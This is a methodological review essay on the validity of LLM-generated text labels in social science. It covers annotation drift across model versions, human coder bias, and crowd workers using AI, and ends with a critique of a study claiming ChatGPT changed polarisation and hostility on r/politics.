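Labels are *reliable* if different coders, or repeated runs of a model, produce the same ones, and *valid* if they measure the intended construct. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement between a model and human coders establishes only reliability. The model may have found the right label through a shortcut, such as a word that often appears alongside the construct.

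Human coders can take the same shortcut as a model. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither set correlated above about 0.12 with whether the couples later exchanged contact details. The model and the raters both took negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

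When people use AI to write, an annotator's shortcuts can stop working. For example, an annotator that detects hostility by looking for swearing may agree well with human coders on older posts but miss insults that AI has polished. Comparing it with human coders can reveal this problem only if the sample includes newer posts and the coders recognize polished insults. If the coders also mistake politeness for goodwill, agreement stays high and the study reports a fall in hostility that didn't happen.

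Pita proposes *grain calibration* to expose these shortcuts. Researchers use theory to break the construct into yes-or-no questions. For moral concern about harm, the questions are whether the text refers to suffering, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model answers each question separately and quotes the supporting words, and an explicit formula combines the answers into a label. If the formula gives nearly all the weight to the first question, researchers can see that a clinical report of an injury would count as moral concern.

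Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. The formula's weights are also fitted to human labels, so an error shared by the coders could affect the weights, although researchers would have a better chance of noticing it. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which discusses the method in connection with Portugal's AMALIA model, cautions that the method doesn't establish whether labels predict real outcomes or hold up across populations.

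Researchers can also test validity using evidence beyond the labels themselves. Desai and colleagues use the example of labelling how safe people feel in their neighbourhood. Researchers could test whether the labels correlate with the presence of working street lamps, and whether the model ignores complaints unrelated to safety. For hostility, they could test whether moderators were more likely to lock threads with high scores, and whether the annotator leaves blunt but civil disagreement unmarked. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that no single benchmark or statistical test suits every task.

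### Coders and models can agree on a concept no one has defined

Validity also depends on deciding what to measure. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four established codebooks for recording protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes events where protesters are violent, while another has no minimum size and includes violent protests. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes a dataset on political violence in Pakistan that leaves out all non-violent protests. Two datasets could therefore both record "protests" accurately but have very few events in common.

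Human coders who are given only the word "protest" are likely to ask whether strikes count, and researchers then have to decide. A model given the same word usually returns plausible labels, so the unclear definition can go unnoticed. Halterman and Keith call this failing "silently". Desai and colleagues examined 50 tasks and found that researchers gave only a word or short phrase for the concept in 29 of them, and included a detailed definition in the prompt in just 4.

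Checking a model's labels against those of human coders doesn't make up for a definition missing from the codebook. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of non-violent protests in which those protests had a small positive effect on the outcome and violent events had a strong negative effect. The codebook didn't mention violence, so the simulated coders, who followed it perfectly, mixed the two kinds of event in their labels, and so did the model. Making the model more accurate only clustered the estimates more tightly around the wrong answer, and using the human labels to correct the estimate didn't help.

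The same could happen in research on misinformation. If the codebook covers false statements but doesn't mention misleading true ones, coders and models could agree perfectly and still miss a shift from one to the other. The simulation assumes that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label. A codebook for hostility may never do that, although Nakamura and colleagues found that a clearer codebook can greatly improve agreement.

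### Human labels depend on who the coders are

Suppose 90 percent of human labels are correct. A perfect model would agree with the labels on 90 percent of texts, while a model that reproduced every human mistake would agree on all of them, so ranking models by agreement would put the less accurate one first.

Some disagreement among human coders is related to their social group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarized labels to coders' ethnicity in all but one of the toxicity and hate speech datasets it examined. Gender was also a factor. If most of a panel comes from one group, the majority label will tend to reflect how that group reads a comment.

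Coders' political views may also affect how they label content. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which used six coders living in Germany to label anti-immigrant TikTok comments, acknowledges this possibility and suggests that future studies consider political orientation when recruiting coders. It did not test for the effect, but the human coders in the experiment that Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated did react to party names. Researchers can test for political bias by recruiting coders from opposing sides and running the analysis separately with each side's labels. A finding that appears with both sets of labels is unlikely to come from partisan bias.

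### Coders may rely on AI

Researchers often recruit coders on websites where AI use has become a problem. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). They used a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries, checked the results against keystroke records, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) later reported a rate of around 30 percent for a summarizing task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half.

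The rate of AI use can differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed about 50 people on each of two platforms about drones and privacy. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They found no suspected use in another Prolific group that they had asked to avoid AI, but there were so few suspected cases in the first Prolific group that the difference could be due to chance. These estimates are based on signs such as pasted text and, like those from the earlier studies, cover writing, not labelling.

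In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about 14 percent of researchers who had noticed AI-written answers in their data kept them without treating them differently.

Researchers sometimes supply the AI help themselves by asking people to review a model's labels. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, this raised GPT-4's F1 score to 0.79. The two models' labels often differed, yet Llama also scored 0.79 against people who had seen Llama's suggestions, so the same review process would have made either model look good.

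Showing annotators an AI's labels can also raise their agreement without making the labels more reliable. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the rate at which all five annotators agreed rose from 8 to 38 percent. A reader who saw only the higher figure might conclude that the codebook was clear and the labels reliable. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase, because annotators who saw suggestions failed basic comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't.

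People also accept wrong suggestions when a task has a definite answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed carbon emissions figures that they believed AI had extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to let errors through. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. In a study of AI's effects, reviewers' opinions of AI could therefore influence the reference labels. Having coders choose their own labels before they see the model's avoids this problem.

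### Can a model validate its own labels?

Because human labels are costly and imperfect, Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that doesn't need them. If a label captures something important about a text, a model should be able to use the label to write a similar one. The test has three steps:

1. A model labels the original text, for example as "negative".
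2. The model writes many new texts to fit that label, with a prompt describing the original's topic and style.
3. Software measures how close the original is in meaning to the new texts. The label fails if the original is less similar to them than about 95 percent of texts written for that label would be.

Hansen adds two conditions to prevent circular reasoning. When the model labels the new texts it has written, it must assign the intended label at least 90 percent of the time. Texts written for different labels must also differ clearly in meaning.

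These conditions can expose unstable labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met them when it sorted five financial passages into positive, neutral and negative. With a five-point scale, however, it labelled two of the passages "mostly negative". It then wrote new passages to fit that label, but gave the label to only 5 to 7 percent of them.

In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, 82 percent of the model's labels passed the test for sentences on which human coders had fully agreed, and 68 percent passed for those with low agreement. The model matched the human labels 92 and 65 percent of the time, respectively. Even when their totals are similar, the two methods can approve different labels. The model disagreed with people on 36 sentences, all of which people had labelled neutral, and some of the model's labels for these sentences passed the test. Hansen suggests that the model had noticed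 economic meaning that people missed. The test can't show whether this is true, because its evidence comes from the model's own writing. Researchers could check what share prices did next, since the instructions defined sentiment as a likely effect on the share price.

Hansen acknowledges that one circular error could go undetected. If the model swapped positive and negative when labelling texts, and made the opposite mistakes when writing them, the errors would cancel out. Hansen considers this highly unlikely.

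A complete reversal seems unlikely, but a narrower error could pass more easily. Suppose the model confuses hostility with swearing. It labels a polite insult "not hostile", writes texts without swearing to fit that label, and then labels those texts "not hostile" too. Its "hostile" texts are full of swearing, so the two groups clearly differ. The model could pass the test even though it mislabelled the polite insult. Hansen justifies the test partly by noting that a model uses the same network to recognize and produce text, but this also makes its labelling and writing likely to contain the same error. Using another company's model for the writing might expose some of these errors, but not those common to both models.

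The test is also poorly suited to toxicity research. As Hansen notes, a model may recognize hate speech correctly but refuse to write it. A correct label could then fail the test because of the model's safety training.

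## Do the labels stay the same when the model changes?

A check against human coders measures an annotator's errors at one point in time. If a study covers two years of posts, the model's developer may replace it after the check, and nobody will have measured the new model's error rates. Human coders leave projects too, but researchers can train replacements with the same codebook. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) observe in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that a withdrawn model is permanently unavailable and its successor may behave differently.

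The share of posts that a model labels as toxic can differ between two dates for four reasons:

- The company updates the model without telling users, and its name stays the same.
- The company withdraws the old version, so researchers have to move to a newer one.
- The model gives different labels when it reads the same text twice, because its output is partly random.
- People write differently, or their idea of what counts as toxic changes.

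Annotation drift includes the unannounced update and the forced move to a new version, because both change the annotator. Random variation between runs is noise, and most of it averages out over thousands of posts. A change in how people write can make an unchanged annotator less accurate, as AI-assisted posts did in the toxicity example.

Researchers can measure random variation by having the annotator label the same texts twice on one day. If it labels those texts again six months later and the labels differ more, the annotator has probably changed. To learn whether an unchanged annotator has become less accurate because language has changed, researchers need human labels on recent posts.

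### A new version can create a trend

Suppose 10 percent of posts are toxic in both years of a study. In the first year, the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. The company then replaces it with a version with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97.

- First year: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 7.9 percent.
- Second year: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 11.2 percent.

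Measured toxicity has risen by 3.3 percentage points, or about 42 percent, although true toxicity hasn't changed. Checking overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because the old version labels 96.1 percent of posts correctly and the new one 95.8 percent. The new version applies the toxic label more readily, so it catches more toxic posts but also mislabels more non-toxic ones.

If the researchers relabel the first year's posts with the new version, they get 11.2 percent in both years and the false rise disappears. That is still above the true figure of 10 percent. Relabelling also assumes that the new version makes errors at the same rate on both years' posts.

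### Perspective's scores changed without notice

The best-documented case of drift involves Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares Perspective's old and new scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that developers use to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Perspective scored the openings before September 2020 and rated 21,744 of them above 0.5, the threshold for calling them toxic. When the researchers rescored the same openings in February 2023, only 11,676 were above it. That is a fall of 46 percent, although the paper's text gives 49.

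The change on ordinary posts was probably smaller. The collection's creators chose equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so high-scoring text is far more common in it than on the web. Sentences chosen for high scores will also include some that the old version overrated, and almost any other version would tend to score those lower.

Changes to Perspective also altered a ranking of language models. The Helm leaderboard reported what share of each model's output was toxic, but it had scored the models at different times and therefore with different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when the leaderboard was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored output for all 37 models. The toxic share changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes of rank. The toxic share of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, which moved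 it from 35th to 23rd place (first is the least toxic).

Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The text generated with a technique called UDDIA did not change, but within months of publication, the average score of the most toxic continuation of each opening fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. UDDIA's developers had compared it with older techniques by copying those techniques' scores from an earlier paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

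The updates may well have made Perspective better. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers about or using the tool. They accept that it needed retraining as slurs and coded language changed, but object that Google retrained it without version numbers or a log of changes. Researchers couldn't ask for the old version, and often didn't know they were using a new one.

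### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

Early general-purpose models also changed quickly. *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, about chance level, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had become less likely to work step by step when prompted to.

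The results on opinion questions are more relevant to annotation, since labels such as "hostile" also call for judgement. The 2023 version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* reports that GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of 1,506 public opinion poll questions in March and 22.1 percent in June. An annotator that changed this much would leave most posts without a label. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question both times, but 27 percent of its answers changed. Random variation explains only a small part of that difference, since 2.8 percent of answers changed when the March version of GPT-3.5 was run twice, and 7.0 percent when the June version was.

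The older case closest to ordinary annotation comes from medicine. *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on articles about genetic variants. GPT-4 first labelled each article by whether it contained functional evidence, meaning evidence of what a variant does in the body. It then classified that evidence as showing that the variant causes disease, that it is harmless, or neither. The researchers compared its labels with manual ones for 72 articles.

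Between December 2023 and February 2024, GPT-4's results varied substantially within a day and between days. The variation decreased after 18 January. In 20 runs after that date, GPT-4 found 92.2 percent of the articles that contained functional evidence. It also found 90.0 percent of the evidence that a variant causes disease, but only 74.0 percent of the labels it gave for that category were correct. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could help decide which articles to read first but should not make decisions by itself. Because its behaviour changed in January, error rates from December might not have applied in February.

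### Chatbots still change behind the same name

Companies replaced the models in those cases long ago, but more recent research has found similar changes. *Changing Tunes* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week, the researchers asked the models 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted to the right and became more hedged over time. The drift was small overall but larger for some topics and models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version.

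That study measured chatbots' own answers, not the labels they give to other people's posts. The two are probably related, because a model that hedges more about politics may also choose "neutral" more often when labelling a political post. Such research also needs a stable annotator to place the answers on a left-right scale, because a change in the annotator could look like a change in the chatbots.

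Vasilyev (2026) separated random variation from drift in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups to score, from −5 to +5, the long-term effect of 40 US presidential actions on the country, and to rate 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Two runs of the same set-up on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action.

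Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the order of the list, which was the same for both runs on a day but changed from one day to the next. Researchers who give a model posts in batches could mistake an order effect like this for drift, so they should label each post separately or keep the batches the same. After the first day, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over more than three weeks for four of the five set-ups.

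But monthly averages can hide short episodes. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave a score of zero, meaning no material long-run effect, to 8 percent of actions at one of the two effort settings Vasilyev tested and 14 percent at the other, compared with at most 2.5 percent at other times. Comments containing words such as "uncertain" or "contested" also became about twice as common. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

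Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, which makes the contrast look stronger. However, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly between all the days before the release and all the days after it. If researchers had labelled one month's posts during that week and the next month's posts later, they might have concluded that political opinion had become less moderate.

Mistral's chatbot changed permanently on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The main visible sign of the change was a renamed option. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores moved closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 changed more subtly. On six days it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days it wrote longer comments and gave about twice as many zeros, but its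 scores for the actions were otherwise much the same.

All of these set-ups were consumer chat apps, which give users little control over which version they get. Researchers who label large collections usually use a model through its API, which lets other software connect to it, and they can often choose a particular version there. Vasilyev's results are therefore a warning about model names that don't include a date, but they can't be used to estimate how often research labels drift.

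Refusals can also change suddenly, leaving gaps in the labels. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, which sends models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They caution that the timing doesn't prove the debate caused the change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which followed 12 models for more than 100 days, also found sudden shifts in their answers. If an annotator refused to label posts about abortion for a week, that week could look unusually calm in the data.

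### A new version sometimes makes little difference

Changing the model doesn't always change a study's findings. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) argue that labelling errors rarely overturn conclusions, so researchers often don't need the newest model. They had 14 versions of OpenAI's models identify the parties of politicians in 11 countries from their tweets, and error rates varied little between versions.

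They also looked at how GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo labeled social media posts for offensiveness. The three models missed between 34 and 42 percent of offensive posts and wrongly marked 14 or 15 percent of the others as offensive. About 28 percent of the posts were truly offensive, so the formula for measured prevalence gives between 26 and 29 percent, depending on the model. That three-point spread would matter a great deal in a study of whether ChatGPT had changed the share of offensive posts by a point or two, though not in a comparison of two very different forums.

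Bisbee and Spirling's reassurance is weakest for differential error, which they say can make corrections fail or inflate an estimate. They found substantial differential error in the labels for offensive posts. A study that uses a different annotator for each of the two periods it compares will almost always have differential error. The argument for tolerating an older model therefore also supports using one model throughout.

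### Keeping one version

The simplest precaution is to choose a dated version of a model and use it for the whole project. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this, along with recording the version and making sure it will remain available. Continued availability is hard to ensure with commercial models, because companies withdraw dated versions after a relatively short time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used conversations with xAI's Grok 3 collected in early February 2026. By the time the paper appeared in September, nobody could query that model any more. The paper could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because the old conversations had been saved.

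Perspective's users also need another tool before it closes, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with the move. OpenAI's free moderation service is a possible replacement, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that its model can also change while the name "omni-moderation-latest" stays the same.

Using a dated version of a model doesn't keep everything around it the same. Metaxa and Engler note that companies surround models with filters that block some prompts and answers, and changing a filter can change what users receive. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that small differences in settings or computing environment can also matter. Even the setting meant to minimize randomness doesn't guarantee identical answers. Vasilyev cites research in which accuracy varied by up to 15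 percent between repeated runs at that setting.

Researchers also need to keep the prompt the same. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) warn in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that small changes to a prompt may prevent others from reproducing the labels. A team that improves its prompt halfway through a study has changed its annotator, even if the model is the same.

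#### Models that researchers can keep

Researchers can avoid losing access to a model when its developer retires it by using one with *open weights*, whose parameters they can download and run on their own computers. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) chose six such models for *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* partly because companies can alter or withdraw closed models without notice. They ran every model on the same type of hardware and compressed its parameters in the same way, details another team would need to repeat the work exactly.

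The name of an open model is not enough to identify it either, because developers release successive *checkpoints*, or saved versions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Moving Target* that published safety scores are often reused for later checkpoints without a new test. Researchers should save the exact model files they used.

Open models may be good enough for many tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested models on nine tasks from management research. Whenever a closed model did best, at least one open model showed no statistically detectable difference from it in performance. They recommend using this comparison to choose a backup before a company retires the main model.

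However, a test can fail to detect a real difference between two models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that 100 to 200 documents are typically enough to assess a model. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 15 percent of 200 documents. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in their accuracy would extend about 5 percentage points in either direction. Even identical accuracy wouldn't make the models interchangeable in a study of trends, because they could still differ in sensitivity and specificity.

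#### A fixed model can fall behind the language

Keeping the same model prevents annotation drift, but people keep inventing new insults and in-jokes, which the model may label less accurately. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) points out that a model may label older posts better than recent ones because it saw the older ones in training. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) found a related weakness in the OLMo family of open models, which answered questions about a passage less accurately as edits moved it further from its earlier wording.

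A fixed annotator that misses new insults would show toxicity falling when it wasn't. An updated annotator might catch the new insults but label old ones differently than the previous version did. Detecting either problem requires human labels from both periods.

Human labels can't settle every question about the construct, though, because people's standards also change. Readers in 2026 may find a phrase insulting that readers in 2020 considered harmless. Researchers can judge both years by today's standard to measure whether the writing has changed, or judge each year by its own standard to measure whether people at the time would have found the discussion more or less insulting. Researchers should state in the codebook which of these the study measures.

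### Relabelling the same texts

When all the posts are already available, researchers can protect a comparison between two years by labelling the posts from both years together in random order. If the company updates the model halfway through, the new version will then label about the same share of posts from each year, rather than only the posts from one year. The update could still add errors to the labels.

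Projects that label posts as they appear can keep a control set, a stored collection of texts that they relabel at regular intervals and whenever the model changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended a control set for leaderboards such as Helm, with every model rescored if the control scores change. Regular checks are necessary because companies don't announce every update. Frequent checks are better, since a monthly one could easily have missed the week in which Opus 5 became more neutral.

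The control set also has to be large enough to make a change in the model's behavior clear. In the worked example, a random set of 200 posts would contain about 20 toxic ones, and the number marked as toxic would rise from about 16 to 22 when the version changed. Researchers could easily dismiss that as random variation. Including extra toxic posts makes a change in sensitivity easier to see. If people have also labeled the set, researchers can tell whether sensitivity or specificity has changed, which they can't tell from the total number marked as toxic. Researchers should also add recent posts from time to time, since a control set from 2024 can't test how a model handles the slang of 2026.

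If a company announces a retirement in advance, researchers can run the old and new versions side by side for a while and measure the gap between them. That gap depends on how much toxicity there is, so it is safer to relabel the earlier posts with the new version than to subtract a constant from later results. In the worked example, the gap is 3.3 points when 10 percent of posts are toxic. If true toxicity rose to 20 percent, the old version would measure 14.8 percent and the new one 19.4, a gap of 4.6 points. Subtracting 3.3 from the new result would give 16.1 percent, which overstates the rise on the old scale.

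Hartmann and colleagues have prepared for Perspective's closure by publishing its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers of a new toxicity scorer can run it on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive contains scores from only one period, so it can't be used to recover the unrecorded versions behind earlier papers. It also leaves out the texts for legal and ethical reasons, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

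Missing posts can bring back the false trend. Suppose the first year had 1,000 posts, 100 of them toxic, and moderators have since deleted half of the toxic ones. Only 50 of the remaining 950 are toxic, so the new version would label 7.3 percent of the first year's posts as toxic and 11.2 percent of the second year's. The false rise would be larger than before relabelling. Researchers can avoid this by saving the posts when they first collect them, if privacy rules and the platform's terms allow it. If they saved only the labels, they can run the new version on the surviving posts and compare its labels with the old ones. This would show how the annotator had changed, but not how the new version would have labelled the deleted posts.

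## Did ChatGPT change political discussion online?

Wang and colleagues report two changes on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, in the three months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Liberal and conservative users moved further apart, and comments became less toxic and less hostile. They measured the divergence by counting political phrases, without any language model, and used trained models to measure toxicity and hostility. The divergence is still the weaker result, for a reason unrelated to AI.

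To allow for ordinary seasonal changes, the researchers compared autumn with winter both around ChatGPT's release and a year earlier. They subtracted the earlier year's change from the release year's change and treated the remainder as ChatGPT's effect, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*. The data cover 334,002 people who commented at least once between June and the start of December 2021.

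A comment's political slant score depends on phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress. Phrases such as "gun violence" and "voting rights act" move the score towards −1 (liberal), while "gas prices" and "illegal immigrants" move it towards +1 (conservative). People counted as liberal-leaning if their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021 averaged below zero, and as conservative-leaning if they averaged above zero.

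After ChatGPT's release, slant fell by 0.0030 among liberal-leaning users and rose by 0.0026 among conservative-leaning ones, compared with the year before. Each shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call the change substantial because it would move the median comment from either group into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so a comment that moves even slightly away from zero becomes more extreme than all of them.

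### The groups moved a year too early

The regression results also show how far each group moved within each year. A negative number in this table means the group moved in the liberal direction.

| Change in slant from autumn to winter | Liberal-leaning users | Conservative-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| 2021–22 (comparison year) | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT's release) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

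Neither group moved by more than 0.0003 when ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the reported effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Subtracting that earlier move makes two groups that barely moved appear to have moved apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a deviation from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence, but they still attribute the deviation to ChatGPT.

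A more likely cause is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The comments used to sort people into liberals and conservatives included every comment from the comparison year's autumn. Suppose someone who rarely comments mentions "gun violence" that October. That one comment gets the person classified as liberal-leaning and also moves their autumn average toward the liberal side. In January they write about something else and score zero, so they appear to have become more moderate. This can't happen in 2022–23, because the sorting used no comments from that year.

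The sorting period ended on almost the same calendar day that ChatGPT was released a year later, so regression to the mean would show up as a sudden change in the week of the release. The paper's weekly results do show the groups diverging immediately.

Wang and colleagues tested their method by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on three other dates. With a date one year earlier, the groups appeared to move toward each other by 0.0033 and 0.0030, about as much as they had appeared to move apart after the real release. With a date six months earlier, they appeared to move toward each other by 0.0036 and 0.0020. The researchers take these results as evidence that r/politics was not already polarizing. But a sound method should find roughly no effect on a date when nothing was released, and regression to the mean predicts both false effects. The third date was the midterm election of 8 November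 2022, and neither group appeared to move by more than 0.0009. Regression to the mean also predicts this smaller result, because all the comparison-year comments in that test come from the sorting period.

The evidence linking the shift to ChatGPT has the same weakness. The shift was about four times larger among people who had posted few comments, and their comments also appeared to become longer and more machine-like. But an average based on a few comments varies more by chance, so regression to the mean should be strongest in this group. Comments by its liberal-leaning members shrank by 3.2 words in the comparison year and by another 0.2 words after ChatGPT's release. Their apparent growth of three words is the difference between these two declines. Longer comments are more likely to contain a listed phrase, which may be why people's comments were unusually long in the period used to classify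 them as liberal or conservative.

The researchers could test this explanation by sorting people using only their comments from June to August 2021, which neither comparison uses. If the groups still moved apart, regression to the mean could not be the main cause.

### Political phrases are a poor guide to opinions

Counting phrases avoids circular measurement, but it doesn't necessarily measure what people think. Someone who writes that "voter id laws" keep poor people from voting gets a conservative score for the phrase. By this measure, conservative-leaning users wrote 3.5 million of the comments and liberal-leaning users wrote 2.2 million, which is surprising for a forum with a reputation for leaning left.

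Wang and colleagues compared the phrase scores with those of seven trained classifiers. All seven relationships were statistically significant and in the expected direction, but with 6.9 million comments even a negligible relationship is significant. The best-matching classifier explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in slant, a correlation of about 0.03. The many comments that contain no listed phrase must account for some of this mismatch, and the classifiers may be wrong too, but the comparison still provides almost no support for the phrase scores.

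AI could also affect these scores without changing anyone's opinion. Chatbots tend to write more formally than Reddit users, and formal prose may contain more of the phrases that politicians use in Congress. If so, a user's existing opinion would start to register as liberal or conservative when a chatbot reworded it. This would be differential error, even though the instrument is only a list of phrases.

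### Hostility fell, but so did election fever

Hostility fell in the year when a fall would be expected if ChatGPT had an effect. Compared with the year before, hostility scores fell by 0.0039 among liberal-leaning users and 0.0043 among conservative-leaning users, and they had barely changed in the comparison year. These falls are very small, at 3 to 4 percent of a standard deviation.

The evidence on toxicity is less clear. Scores fell by 0.0022 and 0.0017 in the two groups, and these falls were significant only at the looser 10 percent level. A second analysis, which averaged each person's comments by day, found a larger fall of 0.0033 in both groups, with stronger statistical evidence. Wang and colleagues compare the first result to moving the median comment to the 20th percentile for toxicity. That shift is small in absolute terms because the median comment scores only 0.003 out of 1.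 The estimated fall is about 1 percent of the average score, which is 0.173.

The toxicity scores come from Detoxify. The hostility scores come from word2vec, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. A comment scores as more hostile when the lists for its words are closer to the list for "hate", so a complaint about hating Mondays could easily score higher than a politely worded insult.

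Wang and colleagues cite earlier research to support both measures. None of the paper's tables compares either score with human labels for comments from r/politics, so readers can't check whether the errors differ between the periods.

The midterm election could also explain the decline. In 2022, the autumn comments were written during the election campaign and most of the winter ones after it, while 2021 had no national election. Political arguments may have cooled once the campaign ended. The tests with pretend release dates covered slant but not toxicity or hostility, so they don't rule this out.

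Relative to the year before, hostility fell more among frequent commenters than infrequent ones, although the frequent commenters showed little sign of using ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted comments made the forum calmer and that other people adapted. But much of the difference between the two groups also comes from the comparison year. Within the release year, hostility fell by between 0.0039 and 0.0047 among frequent and infrequent commenters on both sides. This could mean that a new norm spread through the forum within three months, but the end of a campaign would also affect everyone.

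Comparisons with other forums over the same months can help separate these explanations. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared posting in 26 advice communities with posting in 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a less obvious substitute. They also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. In a third group of communities, where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18.3 percent relative to the hobby communities after the release (p = 0.002). But this group had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby communities, which accounted for the whole fall.

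Ibrahim and Zaki point out that comparing a community only with itself a year earlier leaves long-running trends in the estimate. The r/politics study makes this comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki studied the number of posts, not their tone, so their results don't show that hostility on r/politics was already falling. A useful comparison would be an English-language forum about another country's politics, whose users also had access to ChatGPT but were not voting in the midterms.

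### Detecting AI-written comments

To connect any change with ChatGPT, researchers need to know who used it. Reddit doesn't record this, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from four features of each comment: length, use of passive verbs, perplexity and score from an AI-text detector made by OpenAI.

*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

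perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives each a probability of one in a hundred. AI-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to produce likely words. Slogans, clichés and familiar quotations can also have low perplexity, whoever writes them. The median r/politics comment has a perplexity of about 100, measured with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One commenter openly posted ChatGPT's answer to a question about Republican strategy, and its perplexity was about 15.

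The detector was less successful with that comment. It estimated only a 13 percent chance that a person had written it, but this was close to the median of 16.5 percent for the whole collection. The detector therefore rated most comments as AI-written, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed.

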